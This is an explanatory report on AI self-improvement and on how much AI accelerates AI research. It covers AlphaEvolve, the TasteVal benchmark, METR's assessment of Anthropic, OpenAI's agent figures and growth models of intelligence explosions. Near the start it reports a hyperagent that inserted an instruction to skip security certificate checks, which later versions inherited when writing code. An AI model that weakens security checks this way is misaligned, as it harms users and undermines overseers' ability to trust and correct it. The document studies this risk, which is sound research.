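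Pu and colleagues recount an experiment in which this freedom did damage. Roesner and Kohno added tasks with self-signed security certificates to the benchmark that a hyperagent was using to improve. The part of the hyperagent that makes improvements then added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited this instruction just as they inherit useful changes, and they wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

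### Improving algorithms and chips

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves the algorithms and hardware that laboratories use to train models. People define what to achieve, and the system works out how (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any new version. AlphaEvolve then takes a promising program from its database, shows it to a language model along with other past attempts, and asks for changes. It applies the changes, scores the result and stores it for later rounds. A fast model supplies most of the ideas, and a stronger one occasionally suggests better ones. Tests that need little compute remove bad programs before the more demanding tests begin.

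Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which cut the model's total training time by 1 per cent. A 23 per cent speed-up shortens a task by about 19 per cent, so these figures imply that this code took up about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could ever save. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent, and the later ones would probably be harder to find. The larger gain may have been in staff time, since optimizing this kind of code took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

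AlphaEvolve forms a weak self-improvement loop. It runs on Gemini models and sped up the training of their successors, and Novikov and colleagues found that it performs better with better models. But someone has to be able to write the scoring function, which is easy for the speed of a program and harder for most other things a laboratory wants from its next model.

AlphaEvolve has the strongest practical record in 2026 for this kind of improvement. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers now use it regularly in designing the next generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips. It also took two days instead of months to find better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The gain in Gemini's training was only 1 per cent, probably because Google's engineers had left much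 less waste for AlphaEvolve to find.

Other groups have built similar systems for GPU kernels, the small programs that do most of the arithmetic in AI. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) returns error logs and running times to the model along with the score, to show why an attempt failed. Even a simple score can mislead. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) defines speed-up as the running time of a standard version divided by that of the new one, and warns that noise in the standard version's time distorts the result. If a busy computer makes the standard version take 10 per cent longer than usual, every new program's speed-up looks 10 per cent higher than it is. A search that tries thousands of programs tends to pick such flukes unless someone measures the winners again.

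### Changing the model itself

It is much harder for an AI to change a model's parameters or the method that sets them. Zhang and colleagues note that a Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite its own training script and train a new model, but they left this for later because training costs so much. Researchers have therefore tried smaller steps. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* combines AlphaEvolve-style search with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model that proposes the programs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes GENOME, which applies evolution directly to a small set of add-on parameters used for fine-tuning. Both methods adjust an existing model rather than produce a new generation.

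Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suspect that self-improvement faces a more fundamental obstacle than cost. A system that rewrites itself may need an accurate picture of what it is rewriting. They propose that a system can sustain self-improvement only above a threshold of introspection, the ability to simulate its own workings and choose changes accordingly. They take the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who observed in the 1940s that machines usually build things simpler than themselves, and argued that above some critical level of complexity they could build things equally complex or more so. His design for a self-reproducing machine had a working part and a tape describing that part.

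Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that programs with this kind of self-knowledge can exist. If *g* is any computable procedure that takes a program's text and an input, there is a program *e* such that

φ*ₑ*(*y*) = *g*(*e*, *y*) for every input *y*

Here φ*ₑ*(*y*) is the output of program *e* on input *y*. The equation means that a program can obtain its own complete text and compute anything computable from it, including how it would behave in a given case. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the theorem to construct a self-improving program that they prove is equivalent, in a technical sense, to a Gödel machine. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement, which is another reason to rely on tests.

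They find only "quasi-introspection" in current language models, such as some ability to monitor their own thinking. They present the threshold as a hypothesis and acknowledge that their verdict on today's models comes from looking at how the models are built, not from the theorem alone.

The threshold matters most for a single model that rewrites itself unaided. A laboratory has a complete description of its models, because the parameters, code and training data are stored as files, and an AI working there can run copies and measure what a change does. The AI could find better Zulu data without knowing how its own parameters work. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, stops improving after a few rounds, and that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. These failures are part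 of the evidence for the threshold, but they also fit a simpler explanation. They suggest that models need outside tests at least as much as introspection.

Laboratories change parameters mainly by training new models, so in practice an AI would have to choose the data and methods for training its successor. The best public evidence from 2026 on whether AI can do this comes from TasteVal, in which AI models design training experiments for much smaller models.

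### Research taste

Once AI can write and run almost any experiment, the scarce skill is knowing which experiments are worth running. Researchers call this taste. Jaffe and Sherburn divide it into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. TasteVal measures experiment design and interpretation. Its eight open-ended tasks include selecting training data, training language models from scratch, fine-tuning them and making them resist hostile prompts.

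The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes experiments in words, and a second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each researcher gets 40 hours of use on a single H100, a common AI chip, within a 120-hour period. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same limits and the same coding agent, so skilled programmers had no advantage. At least two experts attempted each task. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject first. Models are compared with the best human attempt at each task.

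The main measure is how much computing power each side needs to reach the same score:

multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed / chip-hours the model needed

The multiplier compares how long the expert and the model took to reach the worse of their two final scores. If the model took 20 hours to reach the score an expert had after 40, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to matching the best expert's 40 hours of work in about 17. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied enormously between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task from everyone's average hardly changes its result.

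The comparison favors the humans in some ways, since it compares the model's average over six runs per task with the best human attempt. The model also cost far less, at $282 a run against $9,123 for an expert. But the experts could not use AI to plan their experiments or interpret the results, as many of them presumably would at work.

Between 2023 and December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months. Final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. So recent models have mostly improved by reaching a good result sooner, while the quality of the final result has grown much more slowly.

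Models still have habits that a supervisor would want to correct. The strongest human runs began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and often bundled several training runs into one experiment, which made it slow to abandon a bad idea.

Good taste depends partly on prediction, because a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the limit set by random noise. This ability is a world model of training runs, so self-improvement already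 depends on a kind of world model, though a system can learn this kind from experiment logs without observing the physical world. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. Its multiplier rose by 38 per cent, although with so few tasks that could be chance.

Real research is messier than TasteVal. Each TasteVal task has a clear score that takes minutes to compute, and uses only one chip, a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though there were again too few tasks to rule out chance. The experts weren't tested on this vaguer version, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done.

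None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. None of the human submissions contained anything new either, so this doesn't prove that AI cannot invent. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

TasteVal gives every researcher a problem to solve, so its largest omission is that it doesn't test the choice of problem. Other tests of research judgement have models rank finished papers, or compare the models' ideas with experts' preferences or with papers that later became influential. None of these shows what would have happened if a laboratory had followed the AI's advice. To find out, someone would have to carry out the projects the AI rejected as well as the ones it chose, and wait for the results.

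## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

TasteVal gives an AI one problem, one chip and 40 hours. A laboratory must choose among many problems and divide its chips between them, so a model can do well on such a test without speeding up the development of better models. Between September and December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released evidence on how much AI was speeding up their own research. The headline results range from no significant speed-up at Google to a sevenfold one at OpenAI, but the companies measured different things.

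### Code, hours and progress

Code is the easiest output to count. AI wrote 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50 per cent by the autumn of 2025, and the share has since reached 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adopts, and that the typical engineer there contributes eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

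Neither number measures how much AI speeds up research. AI could write 80 per cent of the code while the total amount stayed the same, if engineers used it only to write code they would have written themselves. The eightfold rise is more informative, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

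Hours saved are a better measure, but they depend on how much of the week goes to work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a researcher spends 40 per cent of the week writing code, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The same work now takes 64 per cent of a week, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as fast overall. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the researcher would be only about 1.7 times as fast, because meetings, thinking and waiting for results would take as long as before.

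Research progress is how quickly new models get better. Extra hours increase it only if there are chips to run the extra experiments and some of those experiments succeed. This rate is what matters for recursive self-improvement. It is also the hardest quantity to measure, because measuring it requires a scale on which a one-point gain means roughly the same thing from year to year.

Even an impressive result on a research task can mean little progress in this sense. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled its speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But this measures only one skill, and speeding up one piece of code may barely shorten a whole training run, as with AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini. A company's real training code also usually has much less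 waste to remove than a test problem.

### Anthropic

The most thorough outside study comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

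METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one capability score. It compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025, including the scores of models that Anthropic never released. METR dated each unreleased model to when most employees could use it, so that a delay in release would not be mistaken for a delay in research.

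| Estimate | Speed since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| An earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

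Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its former rate, making in one year the progress that would previously have taken nearly two. The interval around that figure understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also varied its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

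The result also depends heavily on the earlier period. For example, if the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. But if Anthropic's progress in the first period was unusually slow, and its normal pace was 13.5 points, the ratio would fall to 1.4 without any change in its later progress. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. It gets a figure of 1.4 when it uses every developer's models, and suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

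The unreleased internal models are the best reason to believe that the pace of progress has changed lastingly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation is hard to sustain because the newer internal models continue the steeper trend.

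All of this concerns well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. AP (2026) left out that restriction when it summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Models may be improving more slowly at open-ended work, which the benchmarks could not show. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturated, so they measure further gains less reliably.

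### How much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI?

A company can speed up without self-improvement, by hiring more people, buying more chips or having a good idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed capabilities forward, each took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often much less. This is consistent with METR's view but does not settle the matter, because the remark does not include how much compute the earlier models used.

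METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace has doubled, a simple reading of that guess is that Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR calls its judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

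Anthropic's explanation has changed during the year. Its index was already rising faster with Mythos Preview in the spring, and the company credited advances by human researchers at the time, according to notes published as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The notes also point out that a model's score reflects the work that went into building it, so any help the model gives with research can appear only in the scores of later models.

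In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, it had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for the number of people asked and the framing of the questions, citing its own research on how badly people estimate such speedups (METR, 2026). Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals would be compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the individual gain should be much larger. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

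Cotra starts by dividing a model's capability into two factors:

effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute

The compute multiplier stands for better algorithms, which let a laboratory get more out of the same chips. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. If total growth doubles while training compute grows as before, the whole increase has to come from algorithms:

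new growth in algorithms / old growth in algorithms = 2 + (growth in compute / old growth in algorithms)

The result is 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms used to grow twice as fast as compute. Those values match Cotra's range, which she widens to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step is from algorithms to people. Finding a better algorithm takes both labour and experiments, and Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

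rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, doubling or tripling the rate of discovery takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because a faster laboratory also uses up the easy ideas sooner. By a tenfold gain, she means that each researcher would in effect have ten days to work for every calendar day. This is worth more than replacing each researcher with a team of ten, because the team's members would have to coordinate.

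Cotra's figure is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but this is weak confirmation because her result depends heavily on the square root. If labour counted for a third of discovery instead of half, the same calculation would give 8 to 27. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, on a similar definition covering everything employees do, and thought it very unlikely. In Cotra's model, a fourfold gain in labour would double the growth in algorithms, and total progress would be 1.5 times as fast if compute and algorithms had contributed equally. The calculation is more useful for showing why gains in labour and total progress shouldn't be compared directly than for estimating either.

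METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so the public cannot check it. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible, was that the information could help other developers go faster. The redacted evidence would not necessarily make the case clearer, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

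METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The company has since committed to more openness of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs, and describes plans to give evaluators from several organizations lasting access.

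### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, it has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
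2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had also become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of the acceleration just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

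METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

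The second condition is easier to meet, because AI only has to be a plausible cause, and METR's guess of 80 per cent is enough for that. The first is doubtful on the public numbers. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, and it compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic had an earlier stretch that was faster than that average, the ratio would be lower. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the company could meet the condition by expecting to double its pace, before the scores show it. The published evidence puts Anthropic close to its threshold but doesn't show which side it is on, though people who have seen the redacted material may be able to say more.

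### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released two months before METR's assessment, gives the company's own figures for its research organization up to mid-August. By then, the organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 a day of computation, at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

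An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once, including agents started by other agents. The figure therefore measures how much the researchers use AI, not how much research the AI completes. An hour an agent spends repeating a failed command counts as much as an hour spent finding a serious bug.

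OpenAI's data on task success are a better measure of the quality of the work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The results exclude tasks with unclear outcomes, which may well include much of the open-ended work.

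An agent can save a researcher time even if it needs correcting. If a researcher spends ten minutes correcting an agent that then completes six hours of work, the researcher has gained most of a workday. But someone has to notice the mistake, which limits how many agents one person can supervise.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September, and it aims to have a full automated researcher in 2028. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a much lower bar than recursive self-improvement without human direction, since people at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up a system.

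The company sorted its agents' output into the six phases that Denain, Kwon and Ho proposed at Epoch AI. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were doing more in every phase, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. That fraction is small partly because output was counted in tokens, and a decision to cancel a project can take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But it is also what one would expect if AI first masters the phases where work can be checked quickly.

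AI help with troubleshooting seems to have removed some delays at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down, and attendance has fallen so far that one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. This increase is harder to interpret because OpenAI's computing power grew significantly over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

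OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures. As agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the remaining tasks take up more of researchers' time and delay the rest of the work. The report concludes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but gives no multiplier comparable to METR's 1.9.

### The record of pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of results, the company's record of pretraining loss (its models' loss before any reinforcement learning). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress at prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that developers should use it as a common measure when setting safety standards.

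The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76.

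In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model, so the acceleration does not depend on it. Under standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add compute and data, each further reduction takes more of them than the last, so one would expect the line to flatten.

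The change is striking, but it does not mean that research has become seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year, and loss has fallen abruptly before. It fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would have taken more than three and a half years at the slow rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for the whole first period.

Pretraining loss also doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. Capabilities therefore rose a good deal while loss barely changed, and part of the sevenfold change may come from OpenAI turning its attention back to pretraining. Since the sample consists of OpenAI's own code, newer models may also have an advantage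 if they trained on more code in a similar style.

The record does not show the cause either. Better algorithms, better data and more computing power all reduce loss, whether people or AI find the improvements. Pachocki describes an AI-driven burst of pretraining advances as possible as soon as 2027, which would be odd if AI had already been the main cause of the change in 2026.

Anthropic published its own loss record in response on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows the loss of Anthropic's models falling from the first Claude onwards, and notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, cautions that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. Anthropic's most recent point is an internal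 model from November, after METR's visit ended. According to 机器之心, this model's loss is much lower than its predecessors', and its capability score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. This additional point on the steep part of the line makes it a little less likely that METR mistook a temporary jump for a trend.

### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind seemed to contradict all this in October. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

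In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remarks under the headline *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

If AI writes most of Google's code, it is already helping to build Google's next models. That counts as recursive self-improvement in the loose sense, even if human developers review the code, as The Decoder reports.

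A steady index is harder to reconcile with Kavukcuoglu's remark, but there are at least two possible explanations. One is that the two may be about different things. If AI helps engineers prepare, test and release models sooner, Google can release more models a year, each a smaller step, while capabilities improve at the same rate. The headline about faster releases is some evidence for this.

The other possibility is that progress would have slowed without AI. If ideas get harder to find, as Cotra assumes, a laboratory needs ever more research effort to maintain its pace. AI could supply most of that extra effort and be a major factor in every recent gain, and the index would still rise in a straight line. "No speed-up" would then mean no speed-up compared with the past, while Kavukcuoglu would be comparing Google with what it could have achieved without AI. METR's 1.9 is also a comparison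 with the past, so it could understate how much Anthropic now depends on AI.

Google may also have changed between October and the end of November. That would have been quick, but Anthropic went from crediting human researchers to warning of an imminent threshold in little more than half a year. The companies may also differ for practical reasons. In September Fortune (2026) reported that Google's computing power was still constrained, and that its smaller Flash models took less of it to modify than the larger Pro models, so several teams could try different approaches on Flash at once. Where researchers are already waiting for chips, AI that writes experiments faster mostly adds to the number waiting to run.

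The October finding deserves more weight for now because it refers to a measured trend, while the November remark came without a number. But the October finding is weaker evidence against acceleration elsewhere. Anthropic's trend was also open to dispute until METR added the unreleased models, and a laboratory whose AI only recently became useful for research would not yet see the effect in its scores. Google could settle much of the question by publishing its index and the computing power used for each model.

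## Would self-improvement accelerate or slow down?

Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI adds research effort, but each improvement uses up an idea, and the next one is usually harder to find. A laboratory that has doubled its pace with the help of AI may therefore not be able to double it again. Economists compare the two effects using a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to study technological growth in general. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the AI strategy research group Forethought, describes how others have since applied the model to AI.

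### The growth model

Let *A* be the level of a laboratory's software, meaning how much it gets out of its chips. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. Let *R* be research effort. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The constant *c* only sets the units. λ describes how well researchers work side by side. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. At λ = 0.6 it raises the pace by only 52 per cent, because some of the extra people duplicate each other's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

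growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

With a fixed team and β = 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29 per cent each time the software doubles. That is why human researchers have needed more and more colleagues and chips to keep a steady pace.

If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so *R* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate then varies as *A*^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens on either side of *r* = 1 if the first doubling takes 12 months.

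| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (*r* = 1.2) | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| Third doubling | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 6 months | 33.9 months |
| First ten doublings together | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |
| All doublings, without end | about 15 years | no finite total |

Crossing the threshold does not by itself mean a fast takeoff. With *r* at 1.2, software takes seven and a half years to improve a thousandfold, compared with ten years at a constant pace. A much higher *r* would speed this up. At λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, *r* is 3 and the infinite series of doubling times adds up to about four years.

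The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because every other figure in the table scales with it. If automation cut the first doubling to one month, a thousandfold improvement would take seven and a half months at *r* = 1.2 and less than 17 months at *r* = 0.8, even though progress would be slowing down in the second case. A single large jump in research effort could therefore make progress fast without making it accelerate.

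Software would not become infinitely good after 15 years, because physical limits would intervene. Forethought adds another limit, which the equation leaves out because it treats improvement as continuous. Laboratories improve their systems in steps, training a model that then helps with the next. If each step takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Growth can still be extremely rapid. If each generation's score were the square of the last, a score of 10 would become 100 million in three steps.

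### How large is *r*?

The past gives one way to estimate *r*. If software and research effort both grow steadily, the growth rate of software stays constant only when the gain from extra effort exactly offsets the loss from harder ideas. That happens when λ times the growth of *R* equals β times the growth of *A*, so

*r* = λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

This is why Tom Davidson of Forethought can put the question in words, asking how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

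Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that *r* is about 1, which is the threshold. They take software efficiency to have tripled each year, and staff and chips for experiments to have roughly tripled too. A small error in these figures could therefore move *r* above or below the threshold, and the uncertainty is large. The other estimates they collect for annual software improvement range from 1.5-fold, for training small models, to tenfold, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in February 2026. If research effort triples each year, those estimates make *r* about 0.4 and 2.1.

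The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this computing power counts as research effort, *r* over the same period could be lower than the older data suggest. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out because they think it is still a small part of research spending.

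According to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found that returns may be high enough for self-improvement to accelerate, though the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the returns "comfortably good enough", but only if a shortage of computing power doesn't limit progress.

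Past progress may also be a poor guide because some of it came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering web text, for instance, looks like a gain a laboratory can make only once. Forethought replies that software progress by definition means getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data, so it does not depend on ever more data. This is a fair answer to worries about the quantity of data but a weaker one to Millidge, because a laboratory that has already filtered its data must find its next improvement elsewhere.

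The simple model has another problem, which is that people still do much of the research. *R* doesn't yet double whenever *A* does. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measure how strongly one responds to the other, using Epoch's capability index (ECI) as the link. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

*r* × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of growth in software) > 1

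In Epoch's data, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score, and the paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect. If *r* = 1, each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent to reach the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the switch would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

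The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, or about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high, because people overestimate such gains and labour is only part of research effort.

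Their calculation averages over a period in which the effect was probably growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the next few points could help even more. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose. They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

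### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

So far *R* has been a single quantity, but AI research needs both labour *L*, from people or AI, and computing power *K* for experiments. A common way to combine them is

*R* = [*a* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*a* is the weight on computing power, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose that *a* = 0.5, and that *K* and *L* both start at 1. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If computing power stays fixed, *R* can therefore never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ), however many AI researchers are added.

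| ρ | *R* with 10 times the labour | *R* with 1,000 times the labour | *R* with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
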